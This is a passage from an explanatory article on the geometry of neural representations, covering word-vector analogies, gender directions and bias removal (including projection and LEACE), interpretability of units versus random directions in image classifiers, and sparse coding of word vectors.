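Taking logarithms solves this problem because the logarithm of a product is a sum, with one term per attribute. A table of PMI values therefore has no product pattern for extra dimensions to capture, and the analogy is exact whatever the strengths are. This result is relevant to word2vec because its dot products approximate PMI. When Korchinski and colleagues built vectors from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, those based on logarithms were more accurate on analogies than those based on raw ratios, and they stayed accurate as dimensions were added.

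Real text is noisier than the model, but the noise matters less when the vocabulary is large. With 12 attributes there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible words. The patterns due to attributes grow in proportion to that number, while independent noise in the table's cells grows only in proportion to its square root, which is 64. Korchinski and colleagues also added noise and kept only a random 15% of the words, which removes over 97% of the table. The analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions, though adding many more dimensions eventually brings noise back into the vectors.

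The model also explains the surprising finding that analogies still work after researchers remove direct pairings, such as "man" near "woman" or "king" near "queen", from the training text. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the cells for such pairs from their Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell. The evidence about gender comes from all the other context words, as in the made-up table above, which has no cell for "king" with "queen".

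This counts against the distance theorem as an explanation, because Ethayarajh and colleagues calculate their quantity from the cells that Korchinski and colleagues deleted. If the vectors reproduced every cell, deleting those cells would change the offsets. Compression to a few dimensions, which counts as a source of error in the exact proofs, seems to be part of why analogies work.

Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings don't fit the model and that some attributes are hierarchical. Two later papers extend the approach. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the list of attributes with a tree of categories, in which words that are farther apart co-occur less. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) covers properties that vary continuously and shows why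 a linear function of the embedding can recover them.

### Fillers and roles

A different explanation doesn't involve word counts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, build on Paul Smolensky's idea that a network can store a structure as a sum of "fillers" bound to "roles". In the sequence 2, 1, 7 the fillers are the digits and the roles are their positions. Binding multiplies every number in the filler's vector f by every number in the role's vector r, written f ⊗ r:

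$$f_2\otimes r_{\text{1st}} + f_1\otimes r_{\text{2nd}} + f_7\otimes r_{\text{3rd}}$$

Changing the second digit from 1 to 5 alters only one term, so the offset is (f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂ₙd. Changing 3, 1, 0 to 3, 5, 0 gives this same offset because the terms for the first and third digits cancel.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. Arithmetic on the networks' internal vectors found the right sequence 99.2% of the time. They allowed the question's own sequences as answers, whereas word2vec almost always fails unless the question's own words are excluded. The candidate answers were only the sequences used in the test questions, not all 64 million possible sequences, but they included near misses that shared at least half of their symbols with the right answer.

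Zhang and McCoy also used sentences such as "the doctor will see the patient". In ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, changing the subject in the same way in different sentences gave offsets with an average cosine of 0.89. The offsets they predicted from fillers and roles had a cosine of 0.94 with the real ones. The theory fitted large language models less closely, accounting for 64% to 74% of the variation in the vectors of three such models, compared with at least 90% for three embedding models.

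Zhang and McCoy also tested whether models use the offsets, which the word analogy tests did not do. They gave language models a prompt in which an actor sees a student, followed by "the student will be seen by the". Replacing an internal vector with the one from a matching prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". Shifting the vector by the predicted offset had almost exactly the same effect as replacing it, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and word positions in all three models.

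However, Zhang and McCoy chose inputs with a fixed structure and specified the roles themselves, and they didn't test single words. Applying the filler-role account to "king" would mean treating gender as a role and "male" as its filler. The vector would then be a sum with one term per attribute, much as in the model of Korchinski and colleagues. Unlike the co-occurrence theories of word vectors, the filler-role account doesn't explain why training produces such sums.

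### When offsets should fail

According to the co-occurrence theories, an offset is constant if, for each context word, the relation changes every word's association with that context word by the same factor. A one-to-one relation can still fail to meet this condition. For example, "homeless" occurs near "shelter" and "hopeless" near "romantic", and neither change follows from a general effect of adding "-less". This would explain the score of zero that Gladkova and colleagues found for that relation.

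Words with several meanings should also make analogies fail. "Queen" is a rock band as well as a monarch, so "guitar" is more likely to appear near "queen" than the royal sense alone would predict, with no similar increase near "woman" to offset this. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail because all four words have many senses.

Analogies involving rare words should be less accurate because the words' counts are unreliable. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' data, the typical country and its capital occur together about 3,400 times, and accuracy on common capitals was 95%. The typical country and its currency occur together 19 times, and accuracy was 9%. Chance makes a count of 19 vary by about 23%, compared with 2% for a count of 3,400. Accuracy on currencies may also be low because the relation is many-to-one, with several countries calling their currency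 the dollar or the peso.

Offsets should also fail to match when two pairs don't share the attribute that seems to connect them. A model may not encode a common "hot" feature for boiling water and 100 °C, even though people think of them as equally hot. Cowley and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to check this in Gemma 2 2B and found that the two concepts shared none of their 20 most active features. The attribute model would therefore predict the nearly perpendicular offsets between water words and temperatures, since there is no common term to change.

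## The gender direction in word embeddings

If *woman* minus *man* is a rough estimate of a gender direction, combining several such differences should give a better one. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues did this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). Their direction became the usual measure of gender bias in word vectors, and they also tried to remove the bias by subtracting the direction.

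### Ten word pairs and their shared direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word and every vector scaled to length 1. Their ten pairs were she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They did not expect the differences between the paired vectors to be parallel, because word counts are noisy, different pairs carry different stereotypes, and a word like "man" has other uses ("man the station"). So they used the first principal component of the ten differences as g, the single direction that accounts for as much of them as possible.

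Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average of the vectors. Applied directly to the ten gender differences, this would remove the part they share. The algorithm instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its words, which turns a pair with difference d into d/2 and −d/2. These average to zero, so the shared part is kept. One passage of the paper mistakenly describes the step as ordinary principal component analysis of the differences, as noted in a comment in Responsibly's code.

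Bolukbasi and colleagues report only that g explains the majority of the variance. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a software package for auditing word vectors, gives 60.5% for the same vectors and 12.7% for the next component. With fastText vectors, the first component explains 53.1%. Ten random directions in 300 dimensions would explain about 10% each. If n differences have equal lengths and a cosine of c with one another, the first component's share is

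$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}$$

For ten pairs, a share of 60.5% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.56. This is strong evidence of a common direction, but each pair also differs in its own ways.

### Ranking occupations

To check the direction against human opinion, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten American crowdworkers to rate occupations as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. They scored the same occupations on the difference *she* minus *he*, rather than on g. The occupations scored as most female were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and those scored as most male were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings. Scores from word2vec and GloVe correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.81, so the ranking does not depend on a single training run.

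They measured the overall bias of 327 occupations by their average absolute cosine with g, which was 0.08. They took this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a random direction in 300 dimensions would give an average of about 0.046 for any set of words, so the average for g is less than twice what chance would produce. The correlation with the workers' ratings is better evidence that the scores are meaningful.

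Responsibly's published scores also show that g is better for comparing the two words in a pair than for sorting words into male and female. "Queen" scores 0.35 and "king" −0.15, which are the expected signs. "Convent" scores 0.26, but "monastery" scores 0.01 rather than clearly below zero. Among capitalized words, "Husbands" scores 0.15, which is more female than "Queens" at 0.01.

### The doctor and the nurse

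The paper is best known for its biased analogies, such as the one in its title. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) showed in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that several of these depend on a rule that the answer cannot be one of the words in the question. The table gives the standard method's answers on the Google News vectors.

| Question | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
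| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The method could not have given the unbiased answer to any of these questions. The last column isn't evidence of fairness either, because without the rule the method usually returns one of the words in the question, whatever the subject.

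Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies without choosing the occupation in advance, by searching for pairs of words that are fairly close together and whose difference is most nearly parallel to *she* minus *he*. Of the top 150 pairs, at least five of ten workers judged 72 appropriate (such as queen and king) and 29 stereotyped (such as nurse and surgeon). This search leaves less room for the researcher's expectations, but it too can never pair "doctor" with itself. Its results also depend on arbitrary settings. When Nissim and colleagues used it to find a female counterpart to "doctor", they got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "gynecologist" with 100,000, and "doctors" with a slightly stricter limit on distance.

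People who look for a biased analogy can find one even when they get the query wrong. Nissim and colleagues describe an error by Manzini and colleagues, who reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally reversed the query, so their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police".

Nissim and colleagues write that embeddings do encode human biases, but that analogies are a poor way to detect them. Neither the occupation ranking nor the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) of Caliskan and colleagues uses the exclusion rule. WEAT compares average cosines between lists of words. In Responsibly's run on the Google News vectors, male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect of 1.95 standard deviations.

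### Subtracting the direction

To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from each gender-neutral word v its component along g:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot g)\,g$$

They then rescaled v′ to length 1. Suppose *she* minus *he* is (6, 8, 0), so g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). In the made-up vectors below, "nurse" scores 7×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 5 on g. Subtracting 5g = (3, 4, 0) leaves (4, −3, 2), which scores 4×0.6 − 3×0.8 = 0.

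| Word | Vector | Score on g | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (7, 1, 2) | 5 | (4, −3, 2) |
| receptionist | (7, 1, −2) | 5 | (4, −3, −2) |
| captain | (−7, −1, 2) | −5 | (−4, 3, 2) |
| architect | (−7, −1, −2) | −5 | (−4, 3, −2) |

Words like "mother" should keep their gender, so the method needs a list of exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. The "equalize" step then places the two words of a pair, such as grandmother and grandfather, symmetrically on either side of zero, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. This works only if g orders the two words correctly. In Responsibly's run, where negative scores are male, "Ex_Girlfriend" scored −0.04 and "Ex_Boyfriend" 0.19, so equalizing moved "Ex_Girlfriend" further to the male side, to −0.33.

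After the removal, workers judged 6% of the top 150 generated analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19%. Part of this drop is automatic, because two neutral words now both score zero on g. Their difference is therefore at right angles to g, and a pair like nurse and surgeon can't rank highly. By the 120th pair on Responsibly's list, the scores were zero apart from rounding error, and the pairs included "April" and "June". Little else changed, which is more informative than the drop. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%, and scores on two tests of word similarity changed by less than half a point.

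Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also connect neutral words to one another. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction, g. After they removed the gender component, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football axis, although "bookkeeper" still was. They had no independent measure of how much of this indirect bias remained.

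### What remains after the removal

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether words still clustered by gender bias after the gender direction was removed. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original scores, excluding those on the lists of gender-specific words. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the word vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original bias for 99.9% of words before the removal and 92.5% after it.

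A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words predicted the original gender bias of the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy after the gender direction was removed, compared with 98.25% before. Guessing would get 50%. Removal was less effective for a version of GloVe trained to confine gender to one removable coordinate, where the classifier's accuracy was still 96.53%.

In the toy vectors, for example, all four words score zero on g after the removal, but "nurse" still has a cosine of 0.72 with "receptionist" and −0.72 with "captain". The direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) separates the two groups perfectly. In real vectors, this second direction might reflect office work or caring, which are correlated with gender in the training text. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

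One direction can therefore be an excellent measure of a property without containing all the information about it, just as a thermometer measures the heat of a room but removing it does not cool the room. The remaining clues can each be very weak. Suppose that two groups of words differ on average by δ standard deviations along each of n directions, and that the scores are otherwise independent and normally distributed. The best classifier then has an accuracy of

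$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\sqrt{n}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.25, one direction gives an accuracy of 55%, hardly better than guessing, but a hundred give 89%.

Some of the associations that Gonen and Goldberg recovered aren't stereotypes. Their most female words include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which the lists of gender-specific words had missed. They also didn't repeat the test with a direction unrelated to gender. Words at opposite ends of almost any meaningful direction probably differ in other ways too, so we can't easily tell how unusual 88.88% is. Their main point holds either way, because a program that screens job applications could still learn from the remaining clues to gender.

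Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) retested the removal on GloVe, word2vec and fastText in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* Their first component explained about 48% of the variance. Removing it reduced neutral words' average score on the gender direction almost to zero in all three embeddings, but bias on the association test fell slowly and sometimes rose as they removed more components. Each further removal also changed more of the words' nearest neighbours.

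### Erasing everything a linear classifier can find

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Null It Out* using linear classifiers to find the leftover directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier to predict a property such as gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left.

They ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions mattered more than removing many of them. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing the ten differences that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen by hand. The association test no longer found a significant bias, but a small nonlinear network recovered the bias with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's original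 bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. But for a property with two values, a single well-chosen projection can remove everything INLP is designed to remove. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual convex training losses, exactly when the two groups have the same average vector. This is because a linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average vector. If the averages are equal, the predictor can't separate the groups on average, and any variation in its output within a group only adds to the loss.

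In the toy example, the female words average (7, 1, 0) and the male words (−7, −1, 0). Projecting out the direction between these averages leaves (0, 0, 2) for both "nurse" and "captain", and (0, 0, −2) for the other two words. This removes the gender difference and keeps the other distinction. The mistake was to subtract the direction between "he" and "she" when the occupations differed along another one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tried projecting out the direction between averages on word vectors and found that one projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with less change to nearest neighbours. But INLP did better on the association test.

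Many projections make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least. For a property with two values, it is

$$r(x) = x - \sigma\,\frac{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}$$

where μ is the average vector, Σ is the covariance matrix, and σ points from one group's average to the other's. The formula reads a word's score with the weights Σ⁻¹σ but subtracts along σ. It thus keeps apart the two kinds of object that Yao and colleagues distinguish, and stretching the coordinates before or after erasure gives the same result, which is not true of v − (v·g)g. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the simple subtraction is the special case of LEACE in which the data have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

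LEACE also does less damage in practice than removing principal components, the method Bolukbasi and colleagues used. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) compared the two for removing information about a text's source or language from document embeddings. Removing principal components helped less consistently and strongly reduced scores on a general benchmark.

It is hard to remove one feature without damaging others that overlap with it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two feature directions have a cosine of ρ, projecting out one shrinks the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, or 80% when ρ = 0.6. A different linear map can remove the first feature and preserve the second exactly, but it has to amplify some vectors, and the amplification grows without limit as the directions get closer.

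Embeddings can still reveal gender in other ways when male and female words have equal averages. If half the male words score −1 on some direction, the other half score 1, and all the female words score 0, both averages are 0, but the square of the score shows which group each word belongs to. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to match the groups' whole distributions, and applies LEACE first because matching distributions approximately doesn't guarantee equal averages.

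Gender can also remain readable within a subset of the data. Suppose female nurses score 1 and male nurses −1, while female surgeons score −1 and male surgeons 1. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average zero overall, but anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the score. Ravfogel and colleagues warned about this, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies erasure that has to hold within each group of the task.

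In a deep network, later layers can rebuild what an earlier erasure removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from the model's internal vectors. Within one attention sub-layer, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as without the erasure, because the vectors still held the information needed to compute it. To address this, *LEACE* proposes applying the eraser at every layer in turn.

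## Random directions in image classifiers

Most experiments on word vectors did not compare a named direction with an arbitrary one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made that comparison for image classifiers and found no difference. The paper is better known for its other half, on adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

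### Top images for units and for random directions

The usual way to interpret a unit in an image classifier was to run many images through the network, pick out the ones that activate the unit most, and look for what they have in common. Szegedy and colleagues wrote this as a search. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that a layer produces for image x, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The top image for unit i is

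$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean a dot product and 𝓘 is a set of images that the network did not see in training. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}}\ \langle \phi(x), v\rangle$$

A unit's score is a single activation, whereas the score on v is a weighted sum of every activation in the layer.

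"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports both searches on a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which classifies photographs. It shows the top images for each unit or direction in a row and compares the rows by eye. One unit's row contained zeros, fives and sixes, and the caption calls the unit sensitive to a "lower round stroke". A random direction's row contained only twos and was captioned "lower left loop". The AlexNet rows for units and random directions also looked equally meaningful.

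Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, carries the meaning. They cited word vectors in support, because directions in a word vector space encode relations between words, while single coordinates depend on an arbitrary rotation. The analogy is weak because AlexNet's units, unlike the coordinates of word vectors, form a privileged basis.

### Why almost any direction gives a readable row

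A classifier's later layers tend to place images of the same class close together, and this alone can make the images that score highest on a random direction look alike. Suppose a layer groups images of the ten digits into ten round clusters, and each cluster's centre is twice as far from the middle of the space as a typical image is from its cluster's centre. If the standard deviation within a cluster is 1 along a random direction, the standard deviation of the ten centres is 2. The highest of ten random values leads the next by about 0.54 standard deviations on average, so the leading cluster's centre is about 1.1 ahead of the second.

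The MNIST test set has about 1,000 images of each digit. The top ten images in the leading cluster score at least 2.3 above its centre. An image from the next cluster would have to score 3.4 above that cluster's centre to rank among them, and only about one in 3,000 does. The row will therefore usually show only one digit, or two if their centres have similar scores.

The printed rows fit this account. The rows for random directions mostly repeat one digit or mix two, while most of the unit rows mix several digits that share a stroke. This may be a real difference between units and random directions, but there are too few rows to be sure. A row of twos shows that the layer groups twos together, but not that the direction means "lower left loop", since almost any property of twos would fit the row.

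A row of ten images is also only 0.1% of the MNIST test set, all from one end of the range. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis doesn't explain what the network does with other inputs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how much this matters. They showed crowdworkers nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new images activates it more. Across 767 units in nine models, workers chose correctly about 80% of the time when the new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range.

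For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th, and some units that people had understood well at the extremes became harder to understand. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the less extreme images probably weren't triggering a different kind of response. A name based on the top images can therefore fail to describe images that still activate the unit more than almost all others do.

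### What a blind rating would add

A stronger version of the 2013 comparison would mix rows for units, rows for random directions and rows of randomly chosen images, without telling the raters which is which. The raters would have to predict which new images belong in each row, rather than just name it. The rows of random images would show how well raters do when the images were not chosen for any shared feature.

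Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, show why such a control is necessary. They reran Zimmermann and colleagues' test on two models, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have been right 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could still look at the images that activate the unit least and choose the new image that resembled them less.

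In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 has the larger margin over its own guessing baseline, at about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Raters' confidence is not a good substitute for a control. In the same study, people described features from six vision models and rated how sure they were. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed least for that model.

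### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person reading a row with a set of labelled images. The images have labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
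2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of its image and mark the region above that level.
4. Compare the marked regions M with the regions L that carry the label for each concept.

The score for the comparison is the overlap divided by the total area that either region covers, added up over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

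If a unit marks 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 150,000 and the two regions share 50,000, the score is 50,000/200,000 = 0.25. The score falls if the unit misses lamps or marks things that are not lamps.

A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because when the two regions are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues say that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank.

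They also asked people whether the labels described the units' top image patches. For units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that the raters did not know where each label came from.

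### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues then used the method to test Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion. If most directions correspond to some concept, rotating a layer should change which concepts its axes match but not how many. If training instead aligns concepts with single units, rotation should reduce the number of concepts matched.

Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. When they rotated the layer gradually, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number fell substantially in both.

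The rotation doesn't have to affect classification, because the next layer's weights can undo it, as they can for word embeddings. The number of matched concepts can still fall. For example, if a layer has two units, one responding only to lamps and the other only to wheels, a 45-degree rotation mixes the two responses in each unit.

| Image region | Lamp unit | Wheel unit | First rotated axis | Second rotated axis |
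|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Wheel | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rotated axis marks both lamps and wheels. If they cover the same area, its overlap score with lamps is 0.5, whereas the lamp unit scored 1. The next layer can still recover the lamp unit's value by subtracting the second axis's value from the first's, each weighted by 0.71: 0.71 × 7.1 − 0.71 × (−7.1) ≈ 10. The mixing is much worse with 256 units, because each rotated axis typically gives each original unit a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, so a lamp hardly stands out from everything else that affects the score.

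Zhou and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training works with a rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

A network can therefore classify well without units that match concepts. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, greatly reduced the number of matched concepts without reducing accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but they did not test this.

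### Why both results can be true

Szegedy and colleagues showed that the top images for a random direction can look alike. Bau and colleagues showed that random directions rarely match a concept across a whole dataset. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top image patches for one axis of the rotated layer consistently showed heads. Over the whole dataset, however, that axis overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did, which the top patches alone would not have revealed.

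The two experiments also count differently. If many random directions favour the same few clusters of images, each has a readable row, but together they match only a few distinct concepts. This repetition could explain some of the 80% drop. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units, which agrees with both results. The article's examples of random directions were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such directions are interpretable.

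The overlap score is also a better test of a name than top images are. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 ways of scoring how well a name fits a unit. Both checks start with a name that fits, then alter the labels marking the inputs that have the named property. One deletes half of the labels at random, and the other adds false labels at random until there are twice as many. Either change should lower the score.

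Checking whether a unit's top images fit its name measures recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that have the property. Precision is the share of inputs with the property that strongly activate the unit. The table shows how often the damage lowered four of the scores. The last column comes from a separate test on units with known meanings. In that test, 1 means a score perfectly separates right names from wrong ones, and random guessing gets about 0.

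| Score | Half of the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Separating right from wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Doubling the labels never lowers recall, because top images that already fit the name still fit it after labels are added. A rater who looks only at top images therefore can't tell when a name is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing both checks as necessary but not sufficient, and only five of the 18 scores passed. The checks also test only scores for names, not whether units are better than other directions.

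### Directions better than single units

Single units can be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) searched for better directions automatically. They clustered the activations of a ResNet-50 layer, used each cluster's centre as a direction, and measured how similar its top five images were. The cluster directions scored higher than single units. But a direction that points at a cluster of similar activations is likely to have similar top images, so the objection to the rows of twos also applies here.

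A later study that tested people is more convincing. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested 80 units in each of two networks. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used a form of dictionary learning to describe the layer's activations as positive amounts of ten components. They then chose the component that was most often the strongest. Across three experiments with 481 participants, people matched new images to a component's top images more reliably than to a unit's, especially in deeper layers. The experiments did not include random directions, so they can't settle the 2013 question.

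Another way to test whether units are special, without naming them, is to check whether different networks learn the same ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this with language models, where people often assume that single coordinates are arbitrary. They ran pairs of models on the same 627 sentences, matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in the other, and measured the correlation on sentences not used for matching. They then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's activations.

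The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs. Rotation also made single units worse at predicting brain activity in people who read the same sentences, with correlations falling from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. However, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original units, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes only "partially canonical".

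In these models, most of the agreement between networks remains after a random rotation, so Szegedy and colleagues were largely right about where the shared information is, but they were wrong that single units are no different from random directions. The size of the difference depends on the network and the measure, and the 80% drop in AlexNet is not directly comparable with a 0.02 change in correlation.

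## Sparse coding of word vectors into senses and topics

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a gender direction, but the researcher has to choose gender in advance. Sparse coding is a way to search for many directions at once, without word pairs or labels. It assumes that every word vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few vectors from a shared list, called a dictionary, and estimates both the dictionary and the weights from the word vectors alone.

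### How sparse coding finds its atoms

Sparse coding comes from research on vision. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) used it to explain how certain cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to natural images. They modeled an image as a weighted sum of patterns and searched for patterns that leave most of the weights near zero. They were particularly interested in overcomplete codes, which have more patterns than the data have dimensions.

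An overcomplete dictionary allows many descriptions of the same vector. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is three times the first atom plus four times the second, and it is also five times the third. Sparse coding selects the latter description because it uses one atom instead of two.

For word vectors v_w and atoms A_j of length 1, the aim is to minimise the total squared error

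$$\sum_w \Big\lVert v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j}\,A_j \Big\rVert^2$$

while allowing each word at most k nonzero weights α. Both the atoms and the weights are unknown. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, introduced an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the atoms fixed and find the weights for each vector. Finding the best k atoms exactly would take far too long, so the algorithm usually picks them greedily. It takes the atom with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts what that atom accounts for, picks the next atom by what is left, and stops after k atoms.
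2. Update the atoms one at a time. For each atom, take only the vectors that use it and subtract the contributions of their other atoms. Then replace the atom with the single direction that best fits the remainders, and adjust its weights to match.

With k = 1 and every weight fixed at 1, sparse coding is the standard clustering algorithm k-means. It is therefore like clustering in which an item can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

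k-SVD can get stuck in a poor solution. Aharon and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing atoms that were near-duplicates or rarely used with the data vectors that were described worst. They also tested k-SVD on 1,500 artificial vectors, each made from three of 50 known atoms, and it recovered more of the atoms than two earlier algorithms did. Researchers can't run this test on real word vectors because they don't know the true atoms, or whether any exist.

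### Readable coordinates for existing word vectors

Murphy and colleagues showed in 2012 that sparse coding produces coordinates people can interpret, but they built their vectors from word counts. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to existing word vectors, including word2vec and GloVe. They penalized the total size of the weights instead of setting a fixed limit k on the number of atoms per word. GloVe vectors grew from 300 numbers to 3,000, of which 91% were zero, so each word still used about 270 atoms.

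The new vectors raised the average score across seven tasks and four kinds of vector from 71.0 to 75.2. The average rose to 75.8 when Faruqui and colleagues made the weights nonnegative and replaced every nonzero one with 1, so which atoms a word uses seems to matter more than how much of each it uses. Some of the gain may come from the greater length of the vectors, since a simple classifier can draw finer distinctions with 3,000 inputs than with 300. Two other transformations that created zeros or binary values without lengthening the vectors lowered the average.

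On a five-word version of the word-intrusion test, where guessing would get 20%, judges' accuracy rose from 57% for the original coordinates to 71% for the sparse ones. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, repeated this comparison and added a method of their own, with quite different results:

| Coordinates | From GloVe | From word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' method | 28% | 42% |
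| Subramanian and colleagues' method | 68% | 75% |

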